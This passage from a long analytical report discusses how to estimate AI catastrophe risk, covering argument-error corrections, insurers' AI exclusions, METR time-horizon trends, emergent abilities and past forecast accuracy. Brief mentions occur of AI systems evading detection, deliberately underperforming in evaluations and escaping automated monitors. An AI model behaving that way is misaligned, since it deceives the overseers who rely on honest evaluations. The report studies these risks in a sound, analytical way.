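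0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1.1 in 100,000. This is 11 times the developer's figure, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility that the developer is wrong. Making the safeguard calculation more precise would hardly change the answer, while checking its assumptions could.

A 1% chance of serious error is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. If each part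 has a 99% chance of being adequate, the whole argument has about a 97% chance. In AI the theory is probably the weakest part, because researchers have little experience of how well tests predict what an AI system will do once millions of people use it.

The correction doesn't always raise the estimated risk. If a model gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, the same allowance for error lowers it to 9.9%. The correction matters most when a calculation gives a tiny probability, because almost any alternative is higher. It is therefore useful for testing confident claims that catastrophe is very unlikely, but it gives little reason to raise estimates that are already high.

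A second argument can shrink the error term if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only 1 time in 10,000. But two AI safety arguments that rely on the same tests are not independent, since one misleading test could invalidate both.

The formula's weakness is that someone has to supply the risk in the case where the model is wrong. If that risk were 10% instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example would rise nearly a hundredfold, to about 1 in 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that no model can estimate the probability that it is mistaken. The calculation therefore can't provide a trustworthy final number, but it can show that the developer's figure of one in a million isn't trustworthy either.

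### Pricing detailed scenarios

All of this assumes that somebody has described the catastrophe. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from the problem that nobody can list all the ways advanced AI could cause one. They divide possible events into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those no one has thought of. An analyst who looks only at events that have happened makes the mistake Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is believing that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

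Their remedy is to have one group invent detailed scenarios and another group put numbers on them:

1. An organizing agency writes a specific account of a catastrophe, with places, people, actions and a sequence of events.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do.
3. The agency combines these estimates with the record of real events, publishes the result and starts on another scenario.

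Carpenter and colleagues model their AI scenario on a US government exercise on terrorism insurance. The exercise asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023, and that the wind carried the contamination about 10 kilometers to the northeast. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. In the AI scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose and make a nerve agent, then leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars that 5,000 people ride in.

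A detailed scenario gives the underwriters something definite to judge, and because other people write it, they are free to find a frightening story implausible. The detail also shows where someone could interrupt the sequence of events, for example by monitoring requests for toxic molecules or access to laboratories. The underwriters' estimates can then show how much expected loss analysts miss when they ignore imagined events. If the underwriters expect an attack once in 1,000 years, with losses of $100 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year. In the paper's model, an analyst who picks up only a fifth of such imagined risks would underestimate that loss by $80 million a year.

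The terrorism exercise is a better precedent for estimating damage than frequency, because insurers had to assume the bomb had gone off and mainly estimate what it would cost. For AI, frequency is the harder of the two to estimate. The paper's formula divides the number of events by the years of observation, which gives zero for anything that hasn't happened, so the underwriters would have to use judgment. A specific scenario may help them judge more carefully, but they would still lack the cases and theory that Narayanan and Kapoor say are missing.

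Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The method leaves out whatever nobody has imagined, and a long list of quantified scenarios may make people forget how much is missing. Scenario writers may keep returning to familiar or dramatic themes. The mathematics assumes that catastrophes occur independently, but one successful attack may encourage others, and a power grid failure may spread to the financial system. An AI system trying to avoid detection could also choose actions outside the published scenarios, so the paper suggests keeping some scenarios secret.

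### How insurers treat AI losses

Insurers have a financial reason to find usable probabilities, so their behavior is informative. In 2025 and 2026, many moved to limit their coverage for AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, issued forms in January 2026 that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives a definition broad enough to cover any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. According to Carrier Management (2026), one form removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage, among other harms. The article also quotes a lawyer who sees insurers increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms.

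Another insurer, Berkley, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025. But Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) raises the possibility that some insurers will instead cover AI for an extra premium. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the Verisk exclusion is optional and that existing policies may still cover many AI losses, such as those from a logistics platform whose failure disrupts supplies. Darryl Smith, a lawyer at Clyde & Co, sees the new wording as a step toward pricing the risk, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*.

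This is good evidence that insurers find AI losses hard to price, but weak evidence about catastrophe. Most of the policies concern ordinary business claims, which an insurer may exclude because it has few past claims to learn from, because the courts haven't settled who is liable, or because one faulty model could trigger thousands of claims at once. The last reason is the most relevant to large disasters. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modeled on the US law for nuclear accidents, for catastrophic, correlated losses that private insurers can't absorb. Insurers can refuse to cover a risk they can't price, but a government has to adopt some policy toward AI, even if that policy is to do nothing.

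### Choosing a number, a range or neither

A single probability is reasonable when the event resembles others that forecasters have already predicted and when people will be able to tell whether it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept forecasts of AI milestones, if the milestone is meaningful. They agree with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but consider it nearly useless for policy because the question defined parity by exam performance. For an AI-assisted pandemic, a forecaster could reasonably estimate the probability that AI models will pass a specified test of laboratory skills by 2028. The estimate would be of little use in judging the risk of a pandemic unless the test measured something that attackers need.

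The probability of the pandemic itself is better given as a range, because the steps are known and there is evidence about some of them, but there is no record of such attacks from which to calculate a rate. The range should be given with its conditions, since changing them can alter the estimate as much as changing the forecaster. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Assuming AGI arrived by 2070, they gave 1% for extinction, though that question didn't specify the cause. Some of the disagreement about the danger of AI therefore comes from disagreement about whether AGI will exist.

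Ranges for AI risk will often span a factor of 10 or more, and they need not be symmetrical. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that when an estimate is high, the true risk could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher. If the estimate is 10%, for instance, the true risk can be at most ten times higher.

A wide range of probability estimates may still be enough for a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that would cause $100 billion in damage. Counting only money, the safeguard pays for itself if the annual chance of the attack is above 1 in 5,000. If estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, it is worthwhile across the whole range, and a more precise estimate would not change the decision. If they run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the decision depends on which estimate is right, so it is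 worth finding out which assumption causes the disagreement.

Neither a number nor a range is justified when nobody has described how the harm would occur, or when every step of the description is a guess. Adding a few percentage points for "unknown routes" would only be a guess about how incomplete the list of routes is. It is better to say that the estimate covers only the listed routes, so that readers don't assume the others have zero probability. Being unable to put a range on a described scenario also doesn't show that it is a black swan, since grey swans lack reliable probabilities too.

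## Extrapolating measured trends in AI

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the view that catastrophe is a foreseeable trend relies on records of what AI systems can do. A forecaster chooses a quantity, fits a curve to past measurements, extends the curve to a level that matters and states how far off the forecast could be. The stated error usually covers noise in the measurements, but seldom a change in the trend itself or the possibility that the quantity has little to do with the harm.

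### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's time horizon is the quantity usually extrapolated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files contains a script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or the researchers' own estimate for the 21 tasks without a successful timed attempt.

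Kwa and colleagues then ran 13 AI models, released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times on each task and marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted a curve in which the chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β close to 1. On this curve, the model has about an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour task and is 99% reliable only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less.

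The last step was to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, which assumes exponential growth. The horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, and an AI agent that succeeds usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably complete some and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

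How much reliability is needed depends on the scenario. A company that leaves AI agents to run a laboratory unattended needs them to fail rarely, so the relevant horizon is the 80% one or something stricter. For an attacker who can try again after each failure, the 50% horizon may be enough.

### From one hour to 27 hours, and on to a month

Along with the 3.6-month doubling time, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, 20 months earlier, so the average pace is easy to check:

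log₂(27) ≈ 4.75 doublings

20 months / 4.75 ≈ 4.2 months per doubling

This calculation leaves out the models in between, so its result may differ from METR's estimate of 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about 7 hours.

Suppose the level that matters is a working month of 167 hours, the target Kwa and colleagues used. That is about 6.2 times the current horizon, or 2.63 doublings.

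| Doubling time | Time from 27 to 167 hours | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9.5 months | September 2027 |
| 4.2 months | 11 months | October 2027 |
| 7 months | 18 months | June 2028 |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that this milestone would be reached between late 2028 and early 2031. Every date in the table is earlier than that range, even the one that assumes a return to the old pace. The researchers had warned that a change in the growth rate could make the forecast wrong, and their data contained a possible sign of one. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but the researchers considered that period too short for a reliable extrapolation.

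The required reliability can affect a forecast as much as the trend's slope does. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, today's best 80% horizon is about 5.4 hours. At the fastest pace in the table, month-long tasks would then be nearly 18 months away at 80% reliability, compared with 9.5 months at 50%.

METR also changed the tasks between the two measurements. The *February 2026 progress report* (METR, 2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the human times for the new set are mostly estimates. Cost is a likely reason. *We're actually running out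 of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Some of the growth from one hour to 27 may therefore come from the new tasks and estimates, though the two headline figures don't show whether the change raised or lowered the result.

The trend's slope seems more trustworthy than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the September 2027 date by about four months. Choosing the wrong doubling time from the table would shift it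 by up to nine months. The slope could still be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR's contractors also lacked background knowledge of the projects. On a few fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, so a task that counts as 27 hours might take a maintainer only a few hours.

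Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as working with a limited resource or coordinating in real time, to measure their effect on AI performance. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which suggests that messy work follows the same trend with a delay. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the comparison did not cover the work that matters most for automating research.

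The writer and investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the delay is long and getting longer. He used data that OpenAI and Google published on how often AI agents succeeded at work done by the companies' own staff. According to Faisal's account of the analysis, agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability. METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam inferred these estimates from the models' scores on another index, which adds some error, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

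A constant gap of a factor of 33 would only delay the forecast by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. If the gap is growing, as Naam finds it did between June and October 2026, real work is on a slower trend and no fixed delay will correct the forecast. Four months is a short time to measure a trend, so it is still unclear whether the gap is growing. That matters more to a long-range forecast than the gap's current size.

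Other evidence also indicates that AI agents do worse on real work than on the benchmark. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which found that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. The first figure would put their 50% horizon on those research tasks at a few hours, well short of 27 hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

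Models are weakest at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its staff to use, but the staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scores on this task are rising. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated borderline, while every model a year earlier was clearly below the required standard. However, there are too few judgment tasks to fit a curve.

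Whether this gap is reassuring depends on the route to catastrophe. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, and breaking into a computer system has a checkable result, so the trend is fairly good evidence about such attacks. It is weaker evidence about AI agents taking over a laboratory's research, because that involves choosing what to work on, and it provides little evidence about biological weapons. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with time horizons at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

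### Prices, capability scores and scaling laws

Epoch AI tracks the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That is about a 13-fold fall each year. If the trend applied to a harmful project that needed $1 million of AI use today, it would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. However, the benchmarks consist of short problems, so the price of long agent tasks may fall at a different rate.

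A single example can be far from the average trend. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with a newer model less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, while the average trend would give about a 47-fold fall over 18 months. A forecaster who extrapolated from this example alone would greatly overestimate how fast prices will fall.

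Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these fields automatically, so they can train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. On a fourth benchmark, where models work without external tools, Epoch found no speed-up, but it had too little early data to rule one out.

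Before any of these series existed, forecasters relied mainly on scaling laws. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power law in the computing power used to train it. With their exponent of about 0.05, using ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. Developers could predict a large model's loss from such laws before training it, but they could not tell from the loss which tasks the model would be able to do.

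The rate at which loss falls can also change over time. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, and METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The scaling laws could still hold, because the lines plot loss against release date and OpenAI could have used more computing power or better data. The newer slope is also based on few points, since there are only 13 models in total.

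### Exponential, faster than exponential or S-shaped

Extrapolating the time horizon requires assuming a shape for the curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the data on models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster and faster until it becomes infinite at a definite date. But most of the recent speed-up came after the period this data covers.

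The doubling times published since then seem to show faster-than-exponential growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110 days. But the yearly values are uncertain. For 2024, Kwa and colleagues got 104 days from models released that year, compared with Greenblatt's 185. Greenblatt had also thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, but progress was slower than that.

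Part of the apparent acceleration could come from measuring task difficulty in human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may help explain fast growth in 2024, when the time horizons of many leading models were rising through the 2-to-30-minute range. It can't explain the growth since March 2025, which started from a time horizon of about an hour.

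Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. On this view, benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, so there is no good answer to whether AI is "improving exponentially". This is a serious problem for claims about general capability. It is less of a problem for forecasts about a specific threshold, such as when AI agents will be able to complete month-long software projects, because these only require the measured quantity and the threshold to be in the same units.

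An S-curve, or logistic curve, begins like an exponential and then levels off:

L(t) = A / (1 + e^(−(t − M)/W))

A is the S-curve's ceiling, M is its midpoint, when growth is fastest, and W sets how long the rise takes. Well before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to the exponential A·e^((t − M)/W). A ceiling ten times higher, with a suitably later midpoint, would produce practically the same early data. If the time horizon were going to level off at 1,000 hours, a model at 27 hours would be only about 3% below a pure exponential, far too little to detect when the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. METR does not fit S-curves to the time horizon because tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

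Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, modeled the history of AI as a sum of S-curves, one for each wave of technology. They fitted the curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In their fit, the third wave, based on deep learning, had its midpoint in 2024 and would fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrived. Fitting counts of AI research papers gave a similar midpoint. They concluded that a technological singularity, in which AI comprehensively surpasses people and then improves explosively, was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

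Evidence since then suggests that AI progress was not fastest around 2024. The time horizon has grown faster than before, and OpenAI's loss began its steepest fall in 2026. These results don't strictly refute the fit, because Jin and colleagues counted systems and papers rather than measuring what the systems could do. For the same reason, their counts could not support a conclusion about AI surpassing people, since the number of new systems could fall while each one became far more capable. Their exception for fundamental innovations also makes the forecast hard to refute, because a defender can describe almost any later advance as the start of a new wave.

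Two curves also fit the total count about equally well. The sum of S-curves explained 99.96% of the variation, and the log-periodic power law, which Sornette uses for financial bubbles that accelerate toward a critical date, explained 99.95%. A simple exponential explained 94.5%. A standard measure that penalizes extra parameters barely separated the first two. The counts were thus almost equally compatible with a technology that was leveling off and with one heading for the kind of break associated with dragon kings.

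A good argument for a slowdown depends on identifying what would run out. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written in early 2026, attributes the fast growth to reinforcement learning. It expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of developers' computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the budgets themselves. METR's figures had shown no such slowdown by November. The argument for further acceleration is that AI increasingly speeds up AI research.

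The assumed shape of the trend matters little over a few doublings. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the time horizon would reach a working month in 8.7 months, compared with 9.5 with a constant doubling time. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 17 months instead of 22. Forecasts of a few doublings are therefore much safer than forecasts of ten or more, which depend mostly on the assumed shape.

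### From capability to catastrophe

A forecaster still has to connect capability to harm. METR's article *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) cautioned that it was unclear how the rapid growth corresponded to real-world impact. For harm to follow, someone must have access to a capable system, and either a person must intend harm or the system must behave in ways its developers did not want. Safeguards must also fail, and enough people or vital systems must be exposed to the damage.

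The AI-assisted pandemic described earlier shows how these conditions combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 groups a year want to cause one and half of them can get a suitable AI model. The model gives each of those groups a 1% chance of making the pathogen if nothing stops them. Safeguards fail one time in 10, and one release in five kills more than a million people. The expected number of such pandemics per year is

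10 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

or one in 1,000 years. If better models raised the 1% to 10%, the rate would rise to one in 100 years. If developers also improved their safeguards so that they failed only one time in 100, the rate would return to one in 1,000. The capability term also has a limit. A probability can't exceed 100%, so better models could multiply the risk through this term by at most 100, however long the underlying capability kept doubling. The terms can affect one another too, since cheaper and better models might tempt more groups to try.

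For a loss of control, the number of AI agents in use would replace the number of groups, and the chance that an agent acts against its developers' wishes would replace human intent. Capability measurements are not enough for this route, as METR's assessment of GPT-5 shows. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that METR also used an automated review of the model's reasoning to check that it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances.

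The evidence for these conditions is very uneven.

| Condition | What people can measure | Is there a trend to extrapolate? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Time horizons and benchmark scores | Yes, best for software and mathematics |
| Access | The price of a given level of performance | Yes for price, but price does not show who can get a model or bypass its restrictions |
| Human intent | Misuse attempts that developers detect | No: better detection raises the count even if intent stays the same |
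| Misaligned behavior | Incidents and results of safety tests | No stable series: the tests and the models change together |
| Failure of safeguards | How often monitors miss bad behavior in tests | Not an established one |
| Exposure | How widely organizations use AI, or how well they could contain an outbreak | Only partial substitutes, which differ by scenario |

Safeguards may be the easiest gap to fill. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) described the aim of finding scaling laws for automated monitors, which would show how well one AI system can supervise another as both improve. Forecasters could then compare the trend in what AI agents can do with the trend in how often monitors catch them. Intent is a much harder gap to fill because the groups that matter are few and secretive.

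These gaps limit how much better capability data can improve a forecast. Suppose a forecaster knows the capability term in the pandemic estimate to within a factor of two, but knows the number of groups, the failure rate of safeguards and the exposure to within a factor of 10 each. If all the errors could point the same way, the estimates would span a factor of 2,000. Knowing capability exactly would reduce that to 1,000, while knowing the failure rate exactly would reduce it to 200.

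## Checking past forecasts against what AI did

Anyone who extends a trend toward a dangerous level of capability should know how earlier such forecasts turned out. People have been making dated, numerical forecasts of AI progress since at least 2021, and many of the dates have passed. Defenders of the black swan reading often point to AI's history of surprises, but a system that reaches a predicted level three years early causes planners a different problem from one that does something nobody had described.

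### Scoring a forecast and measuring a jump

Scoring a forecast fairly requires a measurable outcome, a date and a range of likely values, all written down by the forecaster in advance. The scorer then checks where the result fell in that range. A well-calibrated forecaster's results land above the 95th percentile about one time in 20, so a single extreme result proves little. Several extreme results in the same direction suggest that the forecaster's picture of AI is wrong. The sample should also include dull successes, because people mostly remember the famous failures.

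Percentiles show how surprised a forecaster should be, but not how far ahead of schedule the result came. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long-running study of past technologies, expresses that in years of progress at the earlier rate:

jump = (new value − last value) / earlier rate per year − years since the last value

Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. At the old rate, the rise of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential growth, the scorer counts doublings instead. If the time horizon has been doubling every seven months and a new model quadruples the record after three months, those two doublings equal 14 months of progress, so the jump is 11 months.

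Whether a change counts as a jump depends on which curve the scorer assumes. AI Impacts found 11 jumps of more than ten years' progress in the tonnage of British warships from 1637 to 1876 when it extrapolated with straight lines and exponentials, but none when it used a hyperbola.

The formula can also make a change of pace look like a jump. METR's time horizon, for example, doubled about 4.75 times between March 2025 and November 2026. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that would have taken 33 months instead of 20, so the horizon ended up 13 months ahead of the old trend. But it got there through a series of models, so a forecaster who re-estimated the slope every few months had time to adjust.

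### Large jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts applied the measure to 38 trends, from bridge spans to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It calls a jump large if it exceeds 100 years and robust if the result clearly departs from the earlier trend. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and the first atomic bombs raised that to about 4,500 times.

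Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the average rate of large, robust jumps at about 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, 20 separate trends followed for ten years would produce an average of 0.2 such jumps in total. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which uses a broader list, estimates that about 8% of technologies (4 in 50) would show a large, robust jump, compared with 32% of the trends in AI Impacts' sample.

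Neither of the two AI trends in the sample had a jump of ten years or more. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that Grace remarks on a point four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But ten years is too coarse a threshold for today's AI. If a quantity doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump means 17 doublings, or more than 100,000-fold growth. A much smaller jump could surprise almost everyone, so it makes more sense to measure jumps in AI in months.

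Some of the historical jumps were foreseeable. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, put the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of its trend. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can't cover that distance unless it reaches several thousand miles an hour. Grace points out that rocket speeds had been rising faster than aircraft speeds. Someone following rockets, rather than the transatlantic record, could have predicted that the record would jump once rockets had the range. High-temperature superconductors were much harder to foresee. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 a ceramic was found to superconduct above 90.

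A jump may also be the start of faster growth. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who expects the old growth rate to resume after a jump will probably be wrong again.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, launched a contest in which professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks. He scored the first round in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022). On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far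 upper tails of the forecasts.

The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% in 2025, so the result of 50.3% came about three years early. Steinhardt had thought even their forecast for 2025 was surprisingly high. For Samotsvety, a second team he had paid to forecast the scores, 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its range for 2026.

The size of the miss was partly luck. Researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. The record had been about 7% the day before, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the forecasters seem slightly too optimistic. A score at a single date can therefore mislead. Measuring how many years early a result came is less sensitive to the deadline.

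Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the second round and found in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that they held up. The best MATH score in June 2023, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5% when Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing advances would already give 74.2%.

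Within a year, progress on MATH went from a big surprise to something attentive forecasters could predict. Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each would add. His good result was still partly luck, because he missed one source: larger models would also train on more data.

### Smooth loss and sudden skills

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that surprises like MATH are compatible with the smooth curves of the scaling laws, because overall loss is predictable but particular skills can appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues added that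 people can give these models almost any input, so developers can't test for every skill before release.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected many examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities emergent. Smaller models show no sign of them, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from those models. If dangerous skills emerge in this way, a capability curve could look harmless until the next model has them.

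Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement was gradual.

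Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer, a model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors on different digits are independent. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per digit | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

The first column rises in equal steps, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. A researcher who records only complete answers would report a sudden new ability, even though the underlying skill improved steadily.

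This explains many emergent abilities well, but it is less reassuring about danger than the word "mirage" suggests. An attack on a computer network may need ten steps to succeed one after another, and completing only nine could gain the attacker nothing. For harms like this, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one and the jump is real. The same explanation shows that testers can anticipate the jump by measuring success at each step. If they saw the rate per step rise from 70% to 80%, they could work out that two more such gains would make the whole attack reliable. The calculation is rougher for AI agents that can notice a failed step and try again. Testers must also choose the right steps beforehand, which is harder than finding a smooth metric after the jump has happened.

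### What forecasters expected after 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also included short-run questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
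| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters were further off than the experts on all four. One general speed-up in language models could have caused all four misses, so they don't count as independent. Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress too. In the same tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, a simple rule that extended the current trend was more accurate than the typical individual in either group.

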